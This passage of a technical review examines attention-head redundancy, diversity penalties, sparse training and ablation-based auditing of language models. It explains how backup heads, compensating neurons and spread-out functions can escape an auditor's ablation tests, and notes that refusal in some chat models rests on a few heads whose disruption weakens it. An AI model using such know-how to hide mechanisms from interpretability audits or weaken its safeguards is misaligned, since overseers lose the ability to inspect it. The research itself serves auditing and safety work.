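The scores are easy to misread because the sums also pair each head with itself. Eight heads with exactly perpendicular outputs would score $e^{-1/8}$, or 0.882, almost exactly what the model scored without any penalty. By this formula, the outputs were already about perpendicular on average. A score of 0.997 implies an average cosine similarity of about −0.14 between different heads, close to the lowest possible for eight vectors. The penalty seems to have made the outputs point partly in opposite directions, although Li and colleagues describe the result as almost perpendicular.

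The position score has a different flaw. With eight heads and eight tokens, it is −1 both when each head attends to a different token and when every head attends equally to all tokens. Training could therefore satisfy the penalty by making attention uniform instead of dividing the tokens between heads. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the same danger for a related penalty on the covariance between heads' attention patterns. If that penalty is too strong, queries and keys can shrink towards zero, which makes attention uniform, so the design includes a safeguard.

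### Two heads that copy the same name

Suppose a text mentions "Mary" twice and the right next word is "Mary". Head P attends only to the first mention and head Q only to the second. Both copy the name, and either copy is enough for later layers to add 2.0 to the logit of "Mary".

| Heads removed | Cost to the logit of "Mary" |
|---|---|
| P | 0 |
| Q | 0 |
| P and Q | 2.0 |

Either of the two heads can replace the other (the interaction term is 2.0), so an auditor who removes one head at a time would miss both. Their attention patterns don't overlap at all, so the pair would still get a perfect diversity score on any measure of where heads attend.

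A position penalty could even create such a pair. If both heads started out attending to the first "Mary", moving one to the second would reduce the penalty without making the prediction worse. The heads would then attend to different positions but still be just as interchangeable.

An output penalty would detect the overlap between P and Q if they represented the name in the same way. But Li and colleagues compare outputs before each head's own output matrix is applied. Suppose a head's output is two numbers, and P represents "Mary" as (1, 0) while Q represents it as (0, 1). The cosine similarity of these outputs is 0, but the two output matrices can still map them to the same vector. Both heads then write exactly the same thing to the residual stream, and the penalty doesn't detect it. The value penalty has the same weakness.

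Comparing what heads write to the residual stream would fix this, but only for heads in the same layer. Most backup name movers in the IOI circuit are in later layers than name movers they can replace, so a penalty applied within each layer would never compare them.

### Newer penalties

Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, used penalties on heads to reduce hallucination. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to them, and applied two penalties at layer 19 of 24. The first discourages coupling between heads. Two heads count as coupled if their output matrices are similar and they also receive similar gradients. The second compares their outputs over many tokens:

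$$\lVert C_{ij} - I \rVert_F^2$$

Entry $(k, l)$ of $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between the $k$th number in head $i$'s output and the $l$th number in head $j$'s. The matrix compares every number in one output with every number in the other, so it would show that P's first number and Q's second rise and fall together.

Scores on six hallucination benchmarks improved by about 8% on average compared with fine-tuning without the penalties, and scores on knowledge tests hardly changed. The output penalty from 2018 improved the hallucination scores by only 1.5%. Chakrabarti and Balachundar chose each method's settings to improve hallucination scores as much as possible while keeping knowledge scores roughly level.

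It is less clear that the heads became more diverse. The target for $C_{ij}$ is the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on its diagonal. Two heads match it exactly only if each number in one output is perfectly correlated with its counterpart in the other. Their outputs would then be identical except for shifts and changes of scale. The heads could still write these outputs to different directions, but taken literally, this penalty makes the outputs more similar.

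Chakrabarti and Balachundar also tried a target of zero, which sounds more like diversity, but the hallucination scores were 3% to 5% worse. When they inspected the heads, they found rotated versions of similar subspaces, which satisfied the penalty without making the heads functionally diverse. They argue that rotation hid the shared information. That can't be the full explanation, because rotating two sets of outputs doesn't by itself remove the correlations between them. Still, the result shows that heads can pass a diversity test while doing similar work.

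The heads also formed four groups during training instead of all moving apart. Coupling grew slightly within groups and hardly changed on average between them. Chakrabarti and Balachundar think coupled heads cooperate on different parts of a task and are not simply wasteful. An auditor could test this by removing such heads one at a time and in pairs.

Penalties can also reduce accuracy. Mehta, Rangwala and Ramakrishnan (2019), in *Compact Multi-Head Self-Attention for Learning Supervised Text Representations*, added them to a text classifier built on a recurrent network. Accuracy fell on all six datasets, whether they penalised similar attention or similar outputs. On film reviews it fell from 90.0% to 87.4% when they penalised similar attention, and to 80.5% when they penalised similar outputs, the kind of penalty that had worked best in translation. *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential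 Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* (2026) reports that a penalty in a time-series model made heads' attention less similar but cut accuracy from 92.05% to 87.50%. Neither model is a transformer language model, so these results are mainly a reason not to assume that heads can be made more diverse without losing accuracy.

The same idea can apply to other parts of a model. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) penalises correlation between a model's parallel streams instead of its heads. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises overlap between learned features in a two-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on maths problems stayed about the same. The features did not become nearly perpendicular without the penalty.

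*Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for heads to become diverse without special training. It proves that, in an idealised model, the error is lowest when the heads' key matrices read from nearly perpendicular subspaces. These subspaces can be exactly perpendicular if the heads' combined width is no larger than the input's, a condition that GPT-2 small just meets (12 × 64 = 768). The paper takes this result as an explanation of why heads specialise in practice. But *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* links the growing predictability of heads to key subspaces that become more aligned, so real training doesn't seem to move directly towards this optimum.

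### Sparse attention

Another way to change how heads divide the work is to replace the softmax, which gives every token at least a little attention. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, used a function called entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero:

$$p_j = \bigl[(\alpha - 1) z_j - \tau\bigr]_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the attention score of token $j$, the brackets turn negative values into zero, and $\tau$ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax becomes the ordinary softmax, and higher values of $\alpha$ make the weights sparser. For three tokens with scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Entmax with $\alpha = 2$ has a threshold of 0.25 and gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

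Each head learned its own $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. This raised BLEU by 0.11 to 0.91 on four translation tasks, but training ran at about three quarters of the usual speed.

Correia and colleagues measured diversity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the heads' average attention minus the average of their individual entropies. This divergence was higher with entmax than with softmax. Some of the increase could come from sharper attention, since lower individual entropies leave less to subtract. The measure also depends only on where heads attend, so heads P and Q would get the maximum score for two heads.

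Several heads could still share a role when attention was more diverse. The softmax model had three heads that attended to the previous token, and the model with learned $\alpha$ had four. The learned-$\alpha$ model also had two heads that joined the pieces of split words. Heads that share a role may use the information they attend to differently, but an auditor couldn't assume that only one head performs a recognisable role.

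### Heads that can switch off

The 2026 theory in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* helps explain why spare heads survive training. In its model, each sequence contains one useful token, which carries a signal built from $F$ hidden features, and the other tokens are noise. A single layer of $H$ heads has to pick out the useful token and averages the heads' outputs.

At first, all the heads learn the average signal. They later diverge and learn the remaining features, from strongest to weakest. When the researchers pruned trained models with eight heads and four features, they could remove about $H - F = 4$ heads with little loss.

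With ordinary softmax, the remaining heads tend to learn mixtures, such as the sum or difference of two features, rather than one feature each. An auditor could therefore find the right number of necessary heads and still be unable to match each head to a function.

In this model, softmax heads whose features are missing also add noise to the average. The paper examines two alternatives that avoid this. Softmax-1 adds a term to the denominator, so the weights of head $h$ no longer have to sum to a fixed total:

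$$\frac{v\, e^{\chi_{h\ell}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{\ell'} e^{\chi_{h\ell'}}}$$

Here $\chi_{h\ell}$ is the head's score for token $\ell$, $b_h$ is a learned bias and $v$ rescales all heads equally. If every score is low, the head outputs almost nothing. The learned sink score in DeepSeek-V4 works in much the same way. The second alternative, Bayes-softmax, makes heads compete with each other as well. Head $h$ contributes this weight to the layer's output:

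$$\frac{e^{\chi_{h\ell} + b_h}}{\sum_{h'} \sum_{\ell'} e^{\chi_{h'\ell'} + b_{h'}}}$$

Both functions produced more specialised heads than softmax, and Bayes-softmax heads tended to learn single features. In a test with handwritten digits, softmax heads each learned a blend of several digits, while Bayes-softmax heads learned clearly distinct digits. Removing heads that the model needed also reduced performance more than it did with softmax. An auditor would want this, because removing an important head then has a visible effect.

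Bayes-softmax has a drawback for audits, however, because the shared denominator can produce something like a backup. Suppose one head's terms add up to 99 and another's to 1, so the second head supplies 1% of the attention. If an auditor deletes the first head and its terms, the second supplies all of the attention, but if the auditor only zeroes the first head's output and leaves the denominator alone, the second stays at 1%. The result of the ablation would therefore depend on how the auditor removed the head. In the pruning experiment, at least, any such takeover did not make up for the loss of needed heads.

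Surplus heads don't always behave as this theory predicts. In a different simplified task, *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* describes "dummy" heads whose attention and output strengths shrink to nearly zero. An auditor could recognise these heads from their weights alone. How many appear, if any, seems to depend on the random initialisation and the training algorithm.

### Heads in separate channels

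In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) changed the architecture instead. They split the residual stream into a token stream, which only attention layers update, and a context stream, which only MLP layers update. They also divided each stream into channels, one per head, and compared several rules for what can pass between channels.

Under the strictest rule, a head's value and output matrices can use only its own channel. A looser rule, called Kronecker mixing, lets heads share channels, but only by scaling each whole channel by a single number. A model with six heads then needs only a six-by-six table for each matrix, and an auditor can read from it how strongly each head draws on the others. Dense mixing, which ordinary transformers use, has no such limits.

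The restrictions reduced performance somewhat. In models with fewer than 30 million parameters, trained on school materials, the loss was 2.42 with dense mixing and 2.48 with Kronecker mixing in the attention layers. It was 2.50 when attention heads were fully separate, and 2.62 when the MLPs were divided as well.

Kerce and Fox then varied the number of heads under Kronecker mixing while keeping the total width fixed.

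| Heads | Specialisation | Average attention entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 2.9 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 2.81 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 2.80 |

Specialisation here is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the heads' average attention patterns. It doubled as the number of heads grew, while attention became more concentrated and the loss fell slightly. The paper gives no matching figures for an ordinary transformer, so adding narrower heads might have had the same effect without separate channels. Concentrated attention also makes it easier for patterns to differ. The losses are puzzling too. The model with six heads has a loss of 2.84 here but 2.48 in the comparison of mixing rules, although the vocabulary size and number of passes through the data are the same.

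A second comparison does include an ordinary baseline. Kerce and Fox measured how often each head attended most strongly to the word that a pronoun or description refers to. With separate attention channels, one head did so in 48.3% of samples. With dense mixing, several heads each did so in 25% to 30%. This is better evidence that separating channels concentrates a role in one head, though it again measures where heads attend, not what they contribute.

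The channels don't isolate heads completely. Queries and keys still read both streams and all channels, so where a head attends can depend on what any earlier head wrote. In principle, a backup head could still start copying the name when the main head's output is missing.

### Did anyone measure self-repair?

None of the main experiments removed a head and recorded how later components responded.

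| Method | Which redundancy it reduces | What researchers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement penalties (Li and colleagues) | similarity of values, attention or outputs, depending on the penalty | nothing |
| Coupling and correlation penalties (Chakrabarti and Balachundar) | unclear, as coupling grew within groups of heads | nothing in the main experiments |
| Entmax (Correia and colleagues) | similarity of attention | nothing |
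| Softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax (*Specialization of softmax attention heads*) | similarity of learned features; needed heads are also less dispensable | heads, in a model with one layer |
| Separate channels (Kerce and Fox) | similarity of attention | whole streams |

The pruning experiment with softmax variants comes closest to testing whether one head can cover for another, but its model has only one layer, so there are no later layers to respond to the pruning. Kerce and Fox found that removing the token stream raised the loss by 36% and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Those results show that the model needs both streams, but not whether its heads can cover for each other.

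Kerce and Fox offer indirect evidence about compensation. They multiplied all attention scores by 16 in trained models, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by 27% with separate attention channels but by only 16% with Kronecker mixing. They suggest that heads can compensate for each other's errors only if they are linked. If so, separating heads would weaken compensation. But the loss rose by 20% in the ordinary model, whose heads can mix most freely, and a version with dense mixing and gated heads did as badly as the one with separate channels. Freedom to mix therefore can't be the only explanation.

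## Does less redundancy make functions easier to locate?

No published study seems to have trained a language model for head diversity and then searched it for circuits. The closest evidence comes from a vision model trained with a diversity penalty, and from methods that shrink circuits in other ways. Training can make functions much easier to locate, but the strongest results come from limiting a model's connections, which is not the same as making its heads differ.

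### One head or ten

Suppose a function adds 2.0 to the answer's logit, and an auditor who removes one head at a time can detect only changes above 0.3. Whether the auditor finds the function depends on how the heads share it.

| How the heads carry the function | Cost of removing one head | Sum of these costs | Cost of removing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head adds 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
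| Two heads, either of which is enough | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Ten heads add 0.2 each | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A single head is easy to find, because the auditor would miss it only if later layers restored more than 85% of the loss. The auditor would miss both interchangeable heads and all ten small contributors, even though none of the ten compensates for another.

More diverse heads could therefore make a function easier or harder to locate. If a diversity penalty leaves only one of two interchangeable heads able to do the job, the measured effect of removing that head rises from 0 to 2.0. This assumes that the penalty can detect the duplication and that one head ends up with the whole function. If training instead divides one head's work among ten, the measured effect of removing a single head falls from 2.0 to 0.2. This assumes that the function can be divided and that training favours dividing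 it.

Small contributions are the easier problem for an auditor because testing more prompts can reveal them. Suppose the effect of removing a head varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, and the auditor accepts a change as real if it exceeds two standard errors. The detection limit is 0.3 logits with 100 prompts and 0.15 with 400, which is low enough to find each of the ten heads. But no number of prompts will reveal an interchangeable pair, since removing either head alone has no effect.

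Removing heads in groups also works better for small contributions. If the auditor splits GPT-2 small's 144 heads into nine groups of 16, at least one group must contain two of the ten heads, and removing that group causes a drop of at least 0.4 unless removing its other heads offsets it. A random split puts both heads of an interchangeable pair in the same group only about 10% of the time.

The auditor also has to choose a sensitive measure. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that accuracy can't register further damage once it reaches its floor and is coarse near its ceiling. In the IOI task, for example, the right name usually leads by far more than 0.2 logits, so a drop of that size would rarely change the model's answer. The paper also recommends held-out controls to distinguish a repeatable effect from general disruption. General disruption is a particular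 risk when an auditor removes 16 heads at once.

### A vision model with a diversity penalty

Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, trained image classifiers with a penalty on heads that rely on the same features. For each head, they calculated how small changes to the input would alter the model's top score through that head alone. The penalty compares these gradients:

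$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{i \neq j} \operatorname{mean}_{p}\,\cos^2\bigl(g_i(p),\, g_j(p)\bigr)$$

Here $g_i(p)$ is the gradient of head $i$ at image patch $p$, and the mean is over all patches. This penalty compares what the heads use to make a prediction, unlike a penalty on attention patterns.

In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a car or a truck, and the model had to identify the vehicle. During training, 90% of the zeros appeared with a car and 90% of the ones with a truck, so the model could do well by reading the digit. Nicolicioiu and colleagues then tested each head on images where the digit did not predict the vehicle. After ordinary training, many heads carried information about both the digit and the vehicle. With the penalty, most heads predicted one or the other.

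This specialisation had a practical benefit in a second experiment, where the model classified birds shown against misleading backgrounds. When the researchers kept only the best head, accuracy was 88.0% with the penalty and 85.7% without it. They chose that head using labelled images like those in the test set, so they treat the result as an upper bound.

The experiment supports the prediction that diversity makes functions easier to locate, because each head's role became clearer. But the heads had only two features to divide between them, so some must have shared one. Nicolicioiu and colleagues don't report removing the best vehicle head to see whether another could replace it. Two heads could also satisfy the penalty by relying on different visual details of a truck, even if either head alone were enough to identify it.

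### Making every layer predict the answer

A language-model experiment by one of the researchers behind the dual-stream transformer measured ablation effects directly, though it used no diversity penalty. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained a model with six layers of six heads to predict the next token after every layer as well as at the end:

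$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} + 0.1 \sum_{\ell=0}^{4} \frac{\ell + 1}{6}\,\mathcal{L}_\ell$$

$\mathcal{L}_\ell$ is the prediction loss after layer $\ell$. The idea is that layers duplicate each other's work when later layers can produce the answer, and that separate losses push each layer to make its own contribution. A control model had the same architecture and training data but used only the final loss.

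Kerce zeroed pairs of heads and measured the average change in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points.

| Task | Test cases | With a loss at every layer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | −11.4 | −2.1 |
| Gender of pronouns | 16 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Pronouns that need world knowledge | 50 | +1.15 | +0.05 |

The paper summarises these effects as 5 to 23 times larger than in the control. The 23-fold figure comes from the last row, where removing the heads slightly helped in both models. The average effect there was 1.15 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 (a standard deviation of 6.32 across 50 cases), so it is not clearly different from zero. The capitalisation result is more striking, but it is based on eight cases.

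The wide spread in the last row still indicates that individual predictions depended much more on the two heads than in the control, where the standard deviation was only 0.63. But the heads were in the last layer, so no later head could respond to their removal. The control probably lost little because other components were already performing the function, and the comparison provides little evidence about heads that become active only after an ablation.

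Applying a training loss at every layer could even create redundancy, since each layer has to be able to produce an answer. In the model trained this way, 26% of predictions had settled within the first two layers, compared with 5% in the control. An auditor would need to remove heads from several layers together to test whether the early and late layers can replace each other.

### Models with very few connections

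The strongest evidence that training can make functions easier to locate comes from OpenAI's paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

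The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained on/off masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss, with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on general code. They measured size by counting connections between individual neurons and channels, so the result does not mean that a task needed 16 times fewer heads.

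The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections, but its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network.

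Gao and colleagues also tested the model with only the circuits removed, and its performance on the tasks was severely damaged. If the rest of the network had contained a complete backup, the model would have kept performing well. An auditor needs to run the same check before claiming that removing certain components removes a behaviour.

Some redundancy remained, however. In the circuit that determines whether a list is nested, one attention layer averages a signal for open brackets over the text. The next layer contains a head that does essentially the same calculation, and another that copies the earlier layer's result. Both layers write to the same channel. When the researchers zeroed the later layer's contribution to that channel, the loss rose by 0.004 nats per token. When they replaced it with a linear function of the earlier layer's contribution, the loss rose by only 0.0007.

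They therefore left the second layer out of the circuit they describe and scaled up the first to compensate. This makes the algorithm easier to understand, but they warn that careless rescaling can hide important computations. An auditor should keep both layers on the list, because disabling only the first could leave a working copy of the calculation.

The explanation of the circuit also led to a useful prediction. If the model averages bracket signals over the whole text, a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Finding a compact circuit in one model can therefore suggest weaknesses to test for in another.

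The circuits still fall short of a complete explanation. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on other text, which varies, instead of a fixed average. This test was much harder to pass in early experiments. But using the average, called mean ablation, has one advantage over swapping activations between matched prompts. Swapping misses any part of the mechanism that works the same way in both prompts. For example, if both use the same variable name, swapping won't reveal the components that copy the name.

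### The cost of sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Current chips multiply large blocks of numbers efficiently but gain little from zeros scattered at random. Gao and colleagues found that making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its circuits. But they had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

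They propose using sparse models to study ordinary dense ones instead. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Training encouraged the translated activations to match the receiving model's own. It also required mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, to give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

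In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect. They suggest training bridged models on narrow subjects such as deception, which could provide evidence for safety cases.

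Such a sparse model could give an auditor a clear description of an active mechanism but might miss a dormant backup. The bridges learn from the dense model's normal activations, and a backup that writes nothing doesn't affect those activations. The sparse model could therefore closely match the dense model on every training example with no counterpart to the backup.

### What single weights do

In models this sparse, researchers can even study what individual weights do. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) zeroed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".

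They accepted a rule only if keeping the weight just where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping it just where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%. They also rejected rules that covered more than half of the text, and repeated the test on ten new samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
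| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity made the share of weights with a reliable rule about six times as large. But more than four fifths of the nonzero weights in both sparse models had no reliable rule.

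The method also has the usual weakness of single ablations. It describes a weight by what goes wrong when that weight is removed, so a weight with a perfect backup would appear to do nothing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested only MLP weights, so their results don't show whether sparse training leaves fewer interchangeable attention heads.

### Making attention sparse after training

Developers are more likely to adopt a method that works on models they already have. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-7B to use fewer links between tokens. For each head, they added a gate $A_{ij}$ that opens or closes the link from token $i$ to token $j$:

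$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\bigl(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\bigr)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and the key, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts their product into a probability. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training then minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} \le \tau$$

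The strength of the sparsity penalty increased automatically while the loss met its target and decreased when the loss rose above it. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its possible links and OLMo 0.44%. The target losses were only slightly above the original losses (3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2, and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo).

Circuits became smaller too. On a prompt where GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 61 heads accounted for 90% of the original model's preference for the right answer, while nine heads did so in the sparse model. Across several standard tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for most of the link between "large" and "small" in the sparse GPT-2, compared with more than 40 in the original.

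These are large improvements for an auditor who wants to know which heads are enough to produce a behaviour, but they are less informative about backup heads. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by replacing one at a time, then kept as many of the top heads as they needed to produce the behaviour. If self-repair gives important heads in the original model low scores, this procedure includes many less important heads before it reaches them. A more accurate ranking in the sparse model may therefore explain part of the fall from 61 heads to nine.

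The sparse model could also have dormant heads, because each gate depends on the current query and key. A head whose gates are closed on a normal prompt could become active if an earlier head failed. An auditor would still have to remove the nine heads and check whether the model can copy the letters without them. The auditor would also have to test the deployed version, since fine-tuning may have changed how the mechanism works as well as its size.

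### Brain-inspired modular training

Another approach places the parts of a function close together. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which assigns each neuron a position in space and penalises strong connections, especially long ones. It also periodically swaps neurons if this would shorten their connections. In a transformer, it can swap neurons only within a head, but it can also swap whole heads within a layer.

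The experiments used two-layer transformers without LayerNorm. Leaving out LayerNorm removes the self-repair that comes from rescaling, so ablation results from these models might not carry over to a normal transformer.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether the method helps automated circuit searches in a network without attention that recognises handwritten digits. To find a circuit for detecting closed circles, Nainani ran the network on a 3, replaced one activation at a time with its value from a run on an 8, and kept the neurons whose replacement brought the output closest to that for the 8.

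| Training method | Difference between circuit and network | Connections absent from the circuit | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
| Penalty on connection strength only | 2.34 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| Full modular training | 1.27 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |

The circuits became smaller and more faithful, but most of the improvement came from penalising connection strength. On a second task, detecting straight lines, full modular training produced circuits only slightly more faithful than those from the simpler penalty (1.33 against 1.38), a difference well within the margin of error. Searches were only about 2% faster than in the ordinary network, and the swaps increased the memory needed for training by almost half.

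Nainani restored activations rather than replacing them, because replacement can miss important neurons in a redundant network. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't test whether modular training reduces redundancy. The network also has no attention heads, so the experiment is better evidence for the general value of sparse connections than for any claim about head diversity.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

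Safety training can also aim to make functions less concentrated. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that several chat models relied on a small share of their heads to refuse harmful requests, so interfering with those heads could weaken refusal. They tried to make refusal more robust by spreading it over more heads.

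Their method, attention head dropout, randomly switches off heads during fine-tuning. On harmful requests, each head in every layer has a 50% chance of being off, and the outputs of the remaining heads double to keep the average total the same. On harmless requests, all the heads stay on. Training combines both kinds of example:

$$\min_\theta\; 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}(\text{dropout } 0.5) + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}(\text{dropout } 0)$$

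Both losses train the model to reproduce its own earlier responses, so for harmful requests it has to produce its usual response with a different random half of its heads each time.

The ten-head example helps explain why this spreads a function. Suppose head $i$ normally adds $w_i$ to the score for refusing. With a dropout rate of $\beta$ and the remaining outputs scaled up, the average total stays the same, but its variance is

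$$\frac{\beta}{1 - \beta}\sum_i w_i^2$$

At a dropout rate of 0.5, a single head worth 2.0 adds either 4.0 or nothing, which gives a standard deviation of 2.0. Ten heads worth 0.2 each have a combined standard deviation of only 0.63, and the chance of losing the whole function falls from one in two to one in 1,024. Dropout therefore creates strong pressure during training to spread the function across many heads.

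After training, the share of harmful responses rose much more gradually as the researchers removed heads. The models also became harder to talk out of refusing. General ability changed little, with scores moving by less than two percentage points in 26 of 28 comparisons across four models and seven benchmarks. The models refused harmless requests about as often as before, so they had not simply learned to refuse everything.

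A refusal mechanism that survives the loss of any few heads is more robust, but an auditor can't find it by removing a few heads. The gradual rise in harmful responses is consistent with either many small contributions or backup heads, since both would make refusal more robust under dropout. Huang and colleagues could tell them apart by measuring the interaction term, which would be about zero if the heads contributed separately.

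Robustness and localisation need not conflict throughout the whole model. Huang and colleagues applied dropout only to harmful requests, so a developer could in principle spread refusal widely while keeping other functions compact. But they didn't check whether functions used on harmless requests also became more spread out.

### Can diverse heads still share a function?

A diversity penalty can be zero even when several heads share a function. Suppose two heads each write a pair of numbers, the first of which is added to the logit of "Mary". One head writes (1, 1) and the other writes (1, −1). Their outputs are perpendicular, so a penalty on similar outputs would be zero. Yet both heads promote "Mary", together adding 2 to its logit. An auditor who removed one head would see the logit fall by 1.

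The same is possible with ten heads. If their outputs are perpendicular and each has length 1, the parts $w_i$ that point in the "Mary" direction must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i^2 \le 1$$

The squares of ten parts of 0.2 sum to only 0.4, so ten heads could add 2.0 in total, have perfectly diverse outputs, and each fall below the auditor's limit of 0.3. Interchangeable heads can also satisfy a penalty, as the two heads that copied "Mary" from different places did.

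*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports a similar difference between representations and heads in trained models. Its transformers had to track several independent hidden factors, which they represented in perpendicular parts of the residual stream. The heads did not need to divide the work in the same way, because the task constrained only the sum of their outputs. Separate representations in the residual stream therefore don't guarantee one head per function.

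A diversity penalty does not necessarily divide functions among heads. The vision experiment found the opposite, and the competing heads in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* tended to learn single features that the model then needed. Division can also happen without diversity training. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, one model spread its use of prior knowledge over 21 heads while another relied mainly on one, a difference the paper attributes to architecture. A penalty on similarity allows a function to be divided but, unlike head dropout, does not directly encourage it.

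Limiting the number of connections discourages both duplicating a function and splitting it across heads. A second copy takes up connections that the model could use elsewhere, and ten heads that each do part of a job usually need more connections than one head that does all of it. This may explain why sparse training has produced compact circuits more convincingly than diversity penalties have. The repeated bracket calculation shows that the limit doesn't always prevent duplication.

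Even without copies, a function may not belong to one definite set of heads. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model that has heads but uses a different mechanism in place of attention. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, one method selected 254 heads, only 13 of which were in the set another method had found. Switching off those 254 heads affected predictions linked to the start-of-text marker at least as much as switching off the other set.

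Each shared head had roughly ten times the effect of an unshared head in the larger set. If the effects add up, though, the 241 unshared heads account for about two thirds of that set's total effect. Switching off either set does damage, so the two can't be perfect backups for each other. They are better evidence that a function can be spread so widely that different searches find different parts of it.

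A researcher looking for leftover redundancy in a diversity-trained model would also have to choose the test carefully. Gong and colleagues' repair measure, which holds a head at its original output, detects a dormant head such as B. It would miss the two heads that copy "Mary", because the second head writes the same thing whether or not the first is present. Holding the second head fixed therefore changes nothing, and its repair score is 0. Removing both heads would show that the model depends on having at least one of them.

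Penalties on heads can't remove some kinds of compensation. Rushing and Nanda found late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when a researcher removes it. If such neurons cancelled 90% of what a single head adds, removing a head that adds 2.0 would lower the total by only 0.2, and the auditor would miss it even in a model with no similar heads. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the usual measure of direct effects becomes less reliable further from the output, which is why researchers have so far found compensating components only in late layers. A model trained for diversity could therefore appear free of self-repair because the test missed it in earlier layers.
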